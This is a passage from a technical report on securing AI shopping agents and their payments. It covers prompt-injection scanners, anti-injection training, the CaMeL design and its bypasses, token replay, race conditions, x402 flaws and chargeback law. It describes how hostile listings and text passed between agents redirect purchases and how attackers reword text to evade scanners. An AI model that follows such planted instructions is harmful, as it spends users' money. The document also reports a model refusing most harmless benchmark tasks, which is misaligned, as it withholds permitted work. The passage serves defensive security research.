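The table shows seven of the scanners. The first column of figures gives false alarms on harmless τ-bench data at each scanner's default setting. For the other two columns, Liu adjusted each scanner to flag 1% of harmless data and measured how many injected instructions it caught.

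| Scanner | False alarms by default | Caught in product names | Caught in AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 90.8% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% |
| Sheltron | 4.4% | 95.2% | 20.1% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 15.2% | 72.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.5% |

A scanner's score on one benchmark poorly predicted its score on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a third benchmark, BIPIA, but its training data included more than a thousand inputs from that benchmark. Horizon-Labs had the best results in both simulated environments. Liu found no overlap between those tests and the training data examined, but Horizon-Labs's developers had trained it on similar material, tool outputs with planted instructions.

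Even a low false-alarm rate per page can stop many purchases, because an agent reads many pages and one false alarm can stop the purchase. At a rate of 1% per page, an agent that reads 30 pages would hit at least one false alarm in about 26% of purchases, if the errors are independent. ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 80.3% of the harmless τ-bench tasks.

Liu therefore advises operators to measure false alarms on their own agent's data and count how many tasks those alarms block. A shop's product pages are a better test than a public collection of prompts. Operators should also find out whether the supplier trained the scanner on the benchmark used to advertise it.

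Louck and colleagues got similar results with the scanner they built into A-VIP as a secondary defence. It rejected none of 1,000 harmless carts based on public product data, but it rejected 6 of 50 harmless texts (12%) in a harder test that included long policies, developer documentation and several languages. They expect adjustments to lower that rate to 2% or less, but have not shown this. The scanner adds an average of 15.6 milliseconds per merchant response.

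A-VIP's optional language check, which compares the meaning of the cart with that of the request, was less precise than arithmetic. In one test, the user wanted shoes for at most $150 and the listed price was $139.99. The check accepted a 10% price increase, to about $154, because the researchers had designed it to tolerate small differences. An exact comparison with the listed price would have rejected the increase.

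A general-purpose language model can also act as a scanner. Liu gave two such models the user's request along with each piece of text and asked whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The models caught 54% to 78% of the injected instructions but needed an extra model call for each piece of text. The best dedicated scanners did better with much smaller models.

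An attacker who can test text against a scanner can often reword it until it passes. Scanners that look for instructions also tend to miss false facts, as the tests with fake safety warnings showed. Scanners can reduce how many crude attacks reach the model, but a clean scan should not replace any of the checks on the cart.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

A developer can also train the shopping model to treat text from outside sources as information rather than commands. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence of this kind, uses training examples that each contain an injected instruction and two responses, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour so it remains useful.

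Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, point out a flaw in this method. The original model often obeys injected instructions, so keeping the new model close to it preserves some of the weakness. SecPO instead keeps the new model close to how the original responds to the same text without the injection. They also train on stronger attacks. For each example, another model makes 240 attempts to find an effective injection, and the training uses the best one.

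The result was tested on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. In each of 80 AgentDojo cases, an attacker could make up to 800 attempts and needed only one to succeed. The table also gives results for DTaP, a set of 1,838 fixed attacks on more complex agent tasks.

| Version of the model | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | DTaP attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3% | 50.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign training | 78.8% | 45.9% |
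| SecPO training | 8.8% | 7.6% |

Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability across nine benchmarks after SecPO training. On the six that cover science, mathematics and following instructions, the average score was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after.

Most of the computation happens before deployment. The full procedure took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 processor-hours, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then reused the attacks it had generated to train the larger Qwen model in 56 processor-hours. A company that rents a closed model usually can't train it this way and has to rely on the supplier's training.

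The method requires the application to label untrusted text. A shopping agent would have to put listings and reviews in a separately marked part of the model's input. If the developer puts a listing in the same part as the user's request, the training gives the model no basis for treating the listing as untrusted.

Injected instructions can also be harder to stop when they wait for a later, harmless message from the user before taking effect. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), training with Meta-SecAlign reduced the success of ordinary injections from 18.7% to 0.0%, but delayed ones still succeeded in 11.8% of cases. By the time they took effect, they were in the conversation history instead of the newly retrieved text. These results don't show how well SecPO handles such attacks, because Chen and colleagues published it a month later.

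SecPO's training also covers only instructions, not the false facts described earlier. Claude Opus 5's resistance to false facts suggests that training can help against them too, but the training would need examples in which the right response is to check a claim with another source.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a 2025 design, divides the work between two models instead of relying on a model to recognize an attack. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the listings. For the shoes, it might write a short program that searches three shops, extracts the size and price of each pair, and buys the cheapest suitable pair if it costs $120 or less.

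The second model reads the listings and extracts the values but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It can also enforce rules, such as rejecting a payee taken from a product description. An instruction hidden in a listing might corrupt an extracted value, but it can't add a step to the program.

*Can CaMeLs Talk* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates tasks to others. Each model faced 949 attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when every agent used it. The table compares these gains with the loss of useful work.

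| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 86.6% and 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% and 0.0% | 91.1% and 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% and 0.5% | 78.4% and 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% and 0.4% | 76.3% and 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% and 0.0% | 27.8% and 13.4% |

The task figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because it identified the benchmark as a security test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL brought no measured security gain, and it lowered the share of tasks completed by about 13 percentage points. Stronger attacks might have revealed a benefit.

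Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any results. If a shop unexpectedly asks the buyer to choose a delivery slot, an ordinary agent can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow a path that its program already contains. Shopping may suit this design better than open-ended work does, because most purchases follow similar steps and a developer can prepare for common exceptions.

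The remaining successful attacks exploited how agents pass requests to each other. One agent copied untrusted text into its request to a second agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. A shopping system could have the same flaw if its search agent pasted a product description into an instruction for its checkout agent.

To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues developed multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it. With the separation, GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of harmless tasks, down from 73.2%, but Claude Fable 5's completion rate did not change.

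Both versions of CaMeL still let untrusted data decide which of the planned steps the agent takes. Suppose the program buys a $70 pair if it is in stock and otherwise buys a $98 pair. A false claim that the $70 pair has sold out would make the agent buy the $98 pair without changing the program. CaMeL therefore needs a reliable source of stock data or a confirmation rule to deal with the carts that A-VIP accepted.

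Results outside these benchmarks are less encouraging. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with DataSentinel, a text scanner, in 126 attack scenarios against a GPT-5.1 agent that runs commands on a computer.

| Defence | Attack scenarios stopped | False alarms on harmless runs | Tasks completed |
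|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | Not applicable | 98.4% |
| DataSentinel | 22.2% | 20.9% | 100.0% |
| CaMeL | 54.8% | 4.7% | 77.0% |

This was a demanding test. Kashyap and colleagues ran each scenario five times and counted a defence as failed if the attack succeeded even once. In 15 of the scenarios, the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. They were also comparing these defences with one of their own.

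*INFUSE* (2026) found no clear security benefit from Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, or from a simplified version of CaMeL that left out its separate model for reading untrusted text. Progent also reduced the rate of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Training with Meta-SecAlign did reduce successful attacks. *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to the setting it tested, in which agents ran commands on a computer.

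Such rules are hard to enforce on a command line, because one tool can do almost anything. A shopping agent can have much narrower tools, such as one that pays a named merchant for a particular signed cart. A developer who wants to use CaMeL for purchases should therefore start by replacing general tools, including an unrestricted browser, with ones whose inputs ordinary code can check.

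## Releasing payment credentials and charging only once

After a cart passes its checks, someone has to release a payment credential. The wrong party may obtain it, or one approval may be used for two purchases. The example here is the legitimate cart from the last section, running shoes for $111.84.

### How ACP passes on a card

ACP's method is called delegated payment. In the version that OpenAI documents, the shoe purchase would work like this:

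1. The user saves a card in ChatGPT and approves the total.
2. OpenAI sends the card details directly to the merchant's payment processor, or to the merchant's own card vault if it has one. The request includes an "allowance" that limits what anyone may charge.
3. The processor stores the card and the allowance, and returns a token.
4. OpenAI gives the token to the merchant in the call that completes the checkout.
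5. The merchant presents the token to its processor, which charges the card if the payment fits the allowance.

The allowance specifies the merchant, the checkout session, the currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. Its reason field has only one permitted value, "one_time". Most merchants never handle the card number. Only payment processors and merchants that meet the card industry's level 1 security requirements may connect directly to this part of the protocol.

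The request contains nothing that the user has signed. The processor can verify that the request came from OpenAI, but it relies on OpenAI's claim that the user approved $111.84. If a fault in OpenAI's software raised the maximum to $500, the processor would have no other record to check that amount against.

### What a stolen token is worth

Suppose the token expires at 2:30 p.m., and a thief copies it from a badly protected log at 2:05 p.m., before the shop has used it.

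| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Spending at any other shop | A payment to the shoe shop |
| Checkout session | Payment for a different order at the shoe shop | The order the user already placed |
| Maximum amount | A charge above $111.84 | A charge of up to $111.84 |
| One-time use | Another purchase after the shop has used the token | A chance to use it before the shop does |
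| Expiry | Any charge after 2:30 p.m. | 25 minutes |

If the processor enforces all five limits, an outsider gains almost nothing, because the token can only pay the shoe shop for shoes the user ordered.

A dishonest merchant can charge the full $111.84 and send nothing, since none of the limits concerns delivery. The maximum should equal the final total, because if the agent's software requested a round $200 to be safe, the merchant could take another $88.16.

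"One-time" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's field description rules out reuse "for other flows" but allows use up to the maximum amount, so one processor might permit a single charge while another might permit several that add up to $111.84. A merchant should find out which rule its processor applies.

### Stripe tokens, card-network tokens and AP2's release rule

Stripe's Shared Payment Token was the first product compatible with delegated payment, but it differs in where the card is stored. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the token refers to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. The agent asks Stripe to issue a token for one seller, and the seller charges it without seeing the card number.

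The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 maximum, a 24-hour lifetime and a running total of the amount captured. It identifies the seller but has no field for a checkout session, so the seller's software should record which order each token belongs to and refuse it for any other.

Visa and Mastercard issue tokens that an agent can use at any seller that accepts agent payments. Stripe's Viraj Gupta, quoted in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, describes these tokens as "scoped to the customer's intent". The agent doesn't need a new token for each seller, but a thief isn't limited to one seller either. The protection depends on how precisely the card network knows the customer's intent and whether it checks each payment against that intent.

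A network token can also go inside a token with tighter limits. The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* supplies a network token in place of the card number and limits its use to one merchant, one checkout session and $100. According to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, the company prefers network tokens for this purpose and plans to use them exclusively as more cards support them.

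AP2 adds a condition for release. The merchant may receive a payment credential only after a final Payment Mandate has arrived and passed verification.

| Credential | Where it works | What the issuer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ACP delegated payment token | One merchant and checkout session | A request from the agent's company |
| Stripe Shared Payment Token | One seller | A request from the agent |
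| Card-network token | Many sellers, within the customer's stated intent | The customer's authorization of the agent |
| Credential released under AP2 | Set by the issuer | A verified Payment Mandate for this checkout |

These protections work best together because a narrow token can still pay for something the user never approved, and a verified mandate gives little protection if the merchant then receives a reusable card number. A credential provider could verify the mandate first and then issue a token limited to that merchant, checkout and amount.

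### Looking up the right person's cards

AP2's release rule does not cover the card lookup that happens before there is a cart. In the credential attack by Louck and colleagues, this lookup exposed strangers' payment methods. In AP2's sample code, it takes an email address and returns descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242". Nobody can pay with such a description alone, but it reveals private information and could make a scam caller posing as the bank more convincing.

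Louck classifies trusting the email address as a gap in AP2's specification, because neither the Python nor the Go sample corrects it. The Python sample's credential provider has a related flaw of its own, because it verifies the mandate but not the identity of the party presenting it.

The fix described earlier, in which the credential provider identifies the user from the login session, works only if the language model cannot choose the session either. Ordinary code should store a random session identifier and attach it to the agent's requests. The lookup function should not accept an email address or account number.

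A hostile listing might still cause the model to call the function at the wrong time, but the function would return only the signed-in user's details. The model could pass those details to a merchant, so the provider should return only what the agent needs to offer the user a choice.

A-VIP, the defence by Louck and colleagues, also gives the agent an opaque token that works only once, for one payment processor and one cart. Its main security properties have machine-checked proofs, but these assume an honest credential provider and do not apply if an attacker controls it.

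Attackers now have a reason to steal the session identifier. An operator should therefore keep it out of web addresses and logs, where CoralOS exposed its agents' secrets, and cancel it when the user signs out.

### Keeping merchants' records apart

Many merchants, called tenants, may share one credential provider. Tenant isolation means that no tenant can read or change another's records. Without it, a shoe shop might see payment tokens that belong to a camera shop's customers.

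There is little published evidence on this problem. In the shared payments platform built by Aviv and colleagues, a competing shop could trigger operations reserved for the credential provider. In CoralOS, Louck received events from parts of the system that the connected client had no permission to see. These tests show how isolation can fail, but neither was run on a commercial credential provider, and they don't measure how often real ones leak data.

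The fix is similar to the one for card lookups. The provider should identify the merchant from the key or certificate that authenticated the request, and ignore any merchant name that an agent writes into a message. It should use that identity for every search, charge, refund and receipt.

It also has to check who may act for whom. Checkout.com's version of the ACP endpoint, for example, returns an error if a merchant has not been enabled for the platform making the request. To test that merchants are isolated from each other, an operator can create two with made-up customers and check that every operation for one merchant fails when it uses the other's record numbers.

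### Replay and double spending in AP2

Neither replay nor double spending requires a forged signature. In a replay, someone resubmits a valid record. In double spending, one permission is used to pay for two purchases when the user intended only one.

In AP2 version 0.2, the hashes and signatures described earlier prevent anyone from moving a closed mandate to a different cart or open mandate. An exact copy still passes, because all its hashes and signatures are correct. To reject the copy, a verifier needs a record that it already accepted the original.

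To prevent double spending, AP2 requires the agent to wait for a rejection receipt before it tries another cart. This rule relies on the agent to comply, even though AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors are best able to prevent double spending. Under AP2, they "MAY" reject overlapping mandates or cancel earlier tokens, but are not required to.

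Another problem is that the wording assigns the agent's duty to its "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, yet requires the receipts to be protected from that model. An implementer should enforce the rule in ordinary code and make rejection by the credential provider compulsory. Aviv and colleagues use a clearer requirement in their analysis: each closed mandate may authorize one execution, and an open mandate may authorize several purchases only if its recurrence and budget limits allow them.

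### Checks that remember each mandate

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) describes a verifier that sits between the agents and the merchants and keeps a record of used mandates. It expects two extra values in each mandate, a nonce that may be used only once and a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action.

For each request, the verifier checks the signature and age of the mandate, recomputes the hash from the actual request and tries to record the nonce. If the hash differs or the nonce is already on record, it refuses. The researchers also tested the two new checks separately:

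| Checks | Same mandate sent again | Mandate moved to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the nonce | Blocked | Accepted |
| With the hash | Accepted | Blocked |
| With both | Blocked | Blocked |

The complete verifier stopped every simulated attack and rejected no legitimate requests. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. In a separate breakdown, checking the signature, which any AP2 verifier has to do, took about 2.5 milliseconds. The hash and nonce together added only about 1.2 milliseconds.

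These results come from simulated agents and a mock merchant. Lan and colleagues published them in February 2026, before AP2 version 0.2 added replay defences, so the failures of the signature-only verifier don't describe the current protocol. The perfect detection rate follows from the design, since a lookup in a consistent database always finds a stored nonce.

A payment server could easily store the nonces. The records took up at most about 12 megabytes in tests that each lasted 10 seconds. At the same rate, keeping nonces for the 60 seconds that the researchers propose would take about 72 megabytes.

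Lan and colleagues suggest tolerating clock differences of up to five seconds. An operator that adopts this tolerance should also store each nonce for longer, so that the record of a mandate's use does not expire before the mandate does. The verifier does not protect against a manipulated agent that presents a new, valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

### When two requests arrive at once

A server can remember used tokens and still accept one twice. Busy servers run several copies of the same program, called worker processes, and two of them may receive the same token almost simultaneously:

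| Order of events | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that the token is unused | |
| 2 | | Reads that the token is unused |
| 3 | Marks it as used and approves the payment | |
| 4 | | Marks it as used and approves the payment |

This is a race condition, because the result depends on timing. Louck measured it using the logic of AP2's sample token store. The window is the time between the check and when the worker records the token as used.

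| Setup | Trials with double spending |
|---|---|
| One worker process | 0% |
| Two workers, 0.1-millisecond window | 30% |
| Two workers, 2-millisecond window | 57% |
| Two workers, synchronized requests | 100% |

With one worker, the code never pauses between the check and the update, so another request cannot run between them. A developer who tests with one worker may therefore never see the fault, which can appear later when the company adds a second worker to handle more customers. The percentages come from a reproduction that sends the same token twice, so they don't predict how often ordinary purchases would go wrong.

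Six of the 14 AP2 flaws that Louck reports belong to the same class. One of these six affects the file that tracks recurring purchases, so a limit such as 12 purchases a year could fail.

An atomic update prevents the race by combining the check and the change in one indivisible step. Each worker sends an update that marks the token as used only if it is still unused, and the database returns the number of records changed. Worker A's update changes one record, so worker A proceeds, while worker B's update changes none, so worker B rejects the request.

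All the workers have to use the same database to ensure that a payment is charged only once, because a lock inside one program cannot stop a copy on another server from making the same charge. When Louck ran four copies of the PCAT defence with a shared store that supports atomic updates, no token was spent twice in 200 trials.

Spending budgets need the same treatment. In another of Louck's tests, PCAT received three simultaneous requests for 60 units each from a budget of 100 and approved only one. PCAT also restores the deducted amount if a later step in recording the payment fails. Otherwise, a technical fault could use up the user's budget even though nothing was bought.

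### Retrying without charging twice

Most duplicate requests are probably legitimate retries. Suppose the processor charges $111.84 for the shoes, but the connection fails before the agent receives the reply. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and retrying might charge the card again.

An idempotency key solves this. It is a unique label that the agent's software creates before the first attempt and sends again with every retry. The server handles it in one of three ways:

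- If the key is new, the server processes the request and saves the result.
- If the key and the request both match an earlier attempt, the server returns the saved result without charging again.
- If the key matches but the request has changed, the server returns an error.

ACP returns error code 409 when a retry uses the same idempotency key but changes the request. Before launch, OpenAI requires merchants to demonstrate safe retries and this error for the calls that create and complete a checkout. The request that creates a delegated payment token also has an idempotency key, so retrying after a lost reply need not create a second token.

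Ordinary code has to generate the idempotency key, and the key has to survive a restart of the agent. If the language model generated a new key for each attempt, every retry would look like a new purchase. The server should also save results separately for each merchant, so two shops that choose the same key cannot receive each other's data. It must record each new key atomically, or two simultaneous retries could both count as new purchases.

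An idempotency key does not replace a single-use token. A malicious buyer or merchant can choose another key, but the token's record still shows that it has been spent.

### Card payments and x402

A card payment usually has two stages. The bank first authorizes the purchase and places a hold on the money, and the merchant collects it later. If the item turns out to be unavailable, the merchant can cancel the hold, or refund the customer if it has already collected the money. The cardholder may also be able to dispute the charge.

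x402 has two stages too, but no hold. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, explain how it works on Base. The buyer signs an authorization with the payee, the amount, a period of validity and a nonce. The seller passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the buyer's balance. The seller then prepares the data or service, and the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

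Between the check and the payment, the buyer can spend the money elsewhere or the authorization can expire. After settlement, nobody can reverse the transfer, so the seller can return the money only by making a new payment.

| | Card payment | x402 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before settlement | The bank can hold the money | The facilitator checks the balance but holds nothing |
| After settlement | Refunds and disputes are possible | Only the recipient can send the money back |
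| Protection against a second charge | Records kept by the merchant, processor and bank | A nonce that the blockchain accepts only once |

The nonce prevents the buyer from being charged twice, but the seller can still deliver more than once for a single payment. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* reports a test in which researchers sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live service on a test network. The service granted 248 requests and received one payment of $0.001. The weakness resembles the race in AP2's token store, except that here the seller bears the loss. The seller can fix it by recording the payment and the item in one atomic step before delivering anything.

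A buyer can also pay and get nothing. Anyone who handles the signed authorization, such as the operator of a server between buyer and seller, may be able to submit it before the seller does. The seller still gets the money, because the signature fixes the payee, but the seller's own submission then fails and the seller refuses the buyer's request. *Five Attacks* recommends binding each authorization to one facilitator. A seller could also check the blockchain for the payment before refusing the request.

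Ordinary web infrastructure can also leak paid content. In the same study, a proxy server that stored copies of responses gave a paid result to all 1,000 visitors who had not paid. When the seller's response included a standard instruction not to store it, none of these visitors received the result. None of the three x402 software kits the researchers audited added that instruction automatically.

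#### How secure the facilitators are

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of observed x402 transactions. They found 49 violations of eight security rules, with at least one at every facilitator, and derived 31 vulnerabilities from them. They fully demonstrated only six of the 31, because they did not want to harm other companies:

| Possible harm | Facilitators affected | Fully demonstrated |
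|---|---|---|
| A buyer gets a service without paying | 12 | 2 |
| An attacker takes the facilitator's own assets | 1 | 1 |
| The facilitator pays for an attacker's blockchain operations | 3 | 3 |
| Failed or worthless payments waste fees and disrupt service | 15 | 0 |

For the other 25, the researchers have evidence of high risk but not of a working attack on a live service. Whether a buyer can get something for free often depends on the seller. One of Coinbase's server kits released the paid content after the facilitator checked the payment, even if settlement later failed. It is safest to prepare the content first and release it only after settlement succeeds.

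The asset-theft flaw affected one of the largest facilitators, which ran the buyer's instructions from its own account. Wang and colleagues confirmed the flaw without taking any money. It put the facilitator's funds at risk, but the buyer's signature still limited what could leave the buyer's wallet. A facilitator can prevent this by executing only a fixed form of transaction and rejecting anything extra. By February 6, 2026, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed a total of six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

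A flaw in one facilitator can affect many sellers, since over 93% of the 53,576 seller addresses in the study used a single facilitator. A seller can depend less on its facilitator by checking for itself that payments have settled on the blockchain and by arranging a second facilitator in advance.

Public transaction records show roughly how often payments fail, but not why. About 2% of x402 transactions on Base failed, and more than half of those failures involved an authorization that someone had already used or cancelled. Just 57 senders produced over a million of them. Wang and colleagues note that this could come from automated replay, but also from harmless retries or batch processing.

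#### How long to wait, and how much to risk

A recorded blockchain payment can disappear if the network replaces its latest blocks. Waiting for more blocks reduces this risk. For payments on Base, *Five Attacks* recommends waiting for at least three blocks for items under $1 and at least 12 for those above $10. In its simulations, the typical wait rose from 6 seconds to 25. The researchers chose the rate of block replacement and saw no replacements on the public test network, so the recommendations are cautious guidance and don't reflect a measured risk.

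The Machine Payments Protocol offers another way to handle frequent small purchases. Mao and colleagues describe sessions in which the buyer places money in escrow and then signs a voucher for each use, instead of making a separate blockchain payment each time. The deposit works somewhat like a card hold, because the seller knows the money is there. It can also cap what a faulty agent spends in that session, provided the agent cannot add more money on its own.

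An operator can set a similar cap for an agent that pays through x402 by giving it a separate wallet with a small balance. For example, $5 covers 5,000 stock checks at $0.001 each. If the agent pays the wrong seller, it can lose at most that $5. If the wallet also held the user's savings, the agent could lose those too.

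## Who bears the loss, and what card fraud teaches

A small wallet balance or a tight mandate limits how much an agent can lose, but neither determines who pays for the loss. That depends on contracts, card-network rules and consumer law, most of which predate shopping agents.

### A dispute in which every signature is valid

Suppose a user who wears a US men's size 10 asks an agent for running shoes at no more than $120 and leaves it to buy them when they are in stock. The agent drafts open mandates that allow three product IDs, one of them for the women's version of a shoe. A women's 10 is roughly a men's 8.5. The approval screen lists all three as "running shoes, size 10", and the user approves. On Wednesday night the agent buys the women's pair for $111.84, and the shoes are too small.

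The purchase satisfies every constraint, so no verifier had a reason to refuse it. When the user complains, the bank can ask for the signed records:

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The holder of the signing key approved these products, this price limit and this expiry | What the user asked for and what the screen displayed |
| The merchant's signed cart | The merchant offered this product at this price | Whether the listing described it accurately |
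| Closed mandates | The agent's key approved this cart and this payment | Why the agent chose this pair |
| Receipts | The merchant and the payment processor accepted the mandates | Whether the right shoes arrived |

Aviv and colleagues list accurate display on the trusted surface as a separate security requirement, because a valid signature can't prove what the screen showed.

The records are most useful when a user denies ever authorizing a purchase, because the user then has to explain a signature made with their own credential. If the agent's provider signed on the user's behalf, the evidence is weaker, because the provider might otherwise have to pay for its agent's mistake.

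A bank may also receive incomplete records, because the agent can hide some mandate entries from each party. If the agent's operator deletes the random data used to hash those entries, the bank can still verify the signature but can't see everything the user approved.

The mandates would look the same whichever of these mistakes led to the wrong shoes:

| Cause | Evidence that would reveal it | Party most at fault |
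|---|---|---|
| The agent misread an accurate listing | The saved listing and the user's original request | The agent's provider |
| The merchant listed the women's pair as a men's pair | The saved listing and the delivered shoes | The merchant |
| Someone else's false text misled the agent | Every page the agent read | The author of the text, if anyone can find them |

In September 2026, six large banks asked for a record that would help to separate these cases. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), it would contain the customer's request, the authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment. AP2's mandates cover the authority well. The original request and the pages the agent read are usually in the operator's own logs, which the operator could edit. To let an investigator detect later changes,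 the operator could send a hash of the logs to the credential provider at the time of purchase. The hash would not reveal the user's conversation to the provider.

### A seller hidden behind a marketplace

The dispute is harder to resolve if the shoes came from a marketplace that hides its suppliers, as in the design that Aviv and colleagues describe. The marketplace signs the cart with its own key, and its name appears on the receipt. Unless the marketplace includes the supplier's identity in the signed cart, the AP2 records don't show who packed the wrong shoes.

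This also weakens the user's limits. If the list of allowed payees includes the marketplace, the agent can pay any seller on that marketplace, including one that opened an account yesterday. If the agent never learns a seller's name, the user can't exclude that seller by name after a bad experience.

Whether the user gets a refund depends partly on which business is the merchant of record. If the marketplace is, a card dispute goes to the marketplace, which can refund the user and then recover the money from the supplier. If the supplier is, the dispute goes to a business the user may never have heard of, and a dishonest supplier may already have closed its account.

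Consumer law addresses some of this for human shoppers. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers and to give buyers contact details for the larger ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces to collect similar details from traders. A marketplace could meet these duties by showing the details on a web page that the agent never saves. To make them useful in a dispute, the marketplace should put the supplier's legal name and account number in the cart it signs, and the agent's software should refuse a cart that lacks them.

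### What a chargeback covers

Users who pay by card usually first try to recover their money through a chargeback, the card networks' procedure for reversing a payment. The user complains to the bank that issued the card, which files a claim through the network under one of the network's listed reasons. The merchant's bank then takes the money back from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence, and the network decides if the banks still disagree.

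In the case of the wrong shoes, the outcome of a chargeback depends heavily on the reason the user gives. A fraud claim would probably fail, because the user authorized the agent and it stayed within its mandate. A claim that the goods were not as described would succeed only if the listing or the cart was wrong. If the merchant accurately labelled the shoes as women's and delivered them, chargebacks aren't designed to cover the mistake. The user would have to rely on the shop's return policy or ask the agent's provider for compensation.

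Under AP2, the merchant would also have better evidence than in an ordinary online sale. Merchants complain of "friendly fraud", in which a customer buys something and later denies it. A signed mandate helps a merchant rebut that denial, but it could equally help the merchant win a dispute with an honest customer whose agent made a mistake.

### When US law treats a payment as unauthorized

In the United States, which federal rules apply depends on how the user pays. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its Regulation E cover debit cards and transfers from bank accounts. The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cover credit cards.

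Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized transfers. When a card is lost or stolen, for example, the limit is $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of discovering it, and generally $500 after that. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement can lose more.

A transfer counts as unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. If the consumer gave someone the card or login, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. In the official commentary's example, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given.

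This definition doesn't fit agents well. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the software isn't one, though the company that runs it could be. If the user runs the agent on their own computer, there may be no other person involved. The bank could then argue that the consumer initiated the transfer. If the consumer did, the limits on liability don't apply.

Consider three ways in which an agent could lose $111.84 from a bank account:

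| What happened | Likely position under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong shoes by mistake | Authorized, or excluded because the user gave the agent access |
| A hostile page made the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear, since the user gave access to the agent but not to the fraudster |
| A hostile page made the agent reveal the login, and a fraudster used it | The user has a strong claim that the transfer was unauthorized |

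The user's claim in the last case is strong because, under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if a criminal obtained the means of access by fraud. The middle case is the closest to a successful prompt injection, and the regulation's text is unclear about it.

For credit cards, Regulation Z caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the cap does not cover purchases by an agent with even apparent authority. It also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. That would help if the shop sent a different item from the one in the cart, but not if the agent ordered the wrong item.

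### How European law would treat the same purchase

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. If the payer denies consenting, the provider must refund the money by the end of the next business day unless it has reason to suspect fraud by the payer. The provider can't prove consent merely by showing that its systems recorded the use of the card. An AP2 mandate would therefore be evidence of consent, but a court could still ask what the user had seen and agreed to.

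PSD2 also lets a payer claim a refund within eight weeks if the payee initiated the payment, the payer did not know the exact amount when authorizing it, and the amount exceeded what the payer could reasonably have expected. This could apply to open mandates, which often leave the amount unspecified. The shoe buyer would have a weak argument, having agreed to pay up to $120 and paid $111.84. The buyer in the earlier camera example, who wanted to spend $50 and unwittingly approved $80, would have a better one, though the approval screen did display the higher figure.

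Ordinary consumer law gives the shoe buyer a more useful right. In the EU, people who buy most goods online from a business can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The buyer could return the women's shoes without proving whose mistake it was, though they might have to pay the postage. This right doesn't cover purchases from private individuals, so the buyer again needs to know who the marketplace seller was. The United States has no general federal equivalent for online purchases.

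Human-not-present purchases also conflict with a European security rule that normally requires banks to tie a payer's approval of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. If a user signs an open mandate on Monday, the bank can't tie that approval to a shop and price that the agent doesn't find until Wednesday. Existing rules for payments that merchants initiate under a prior agreement may accommodate some agent purchases, but they suit subscriptions better than a search across many shops. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, lists the wider mismatch between exact legal requirements and unpredictable AI systems as an open question.

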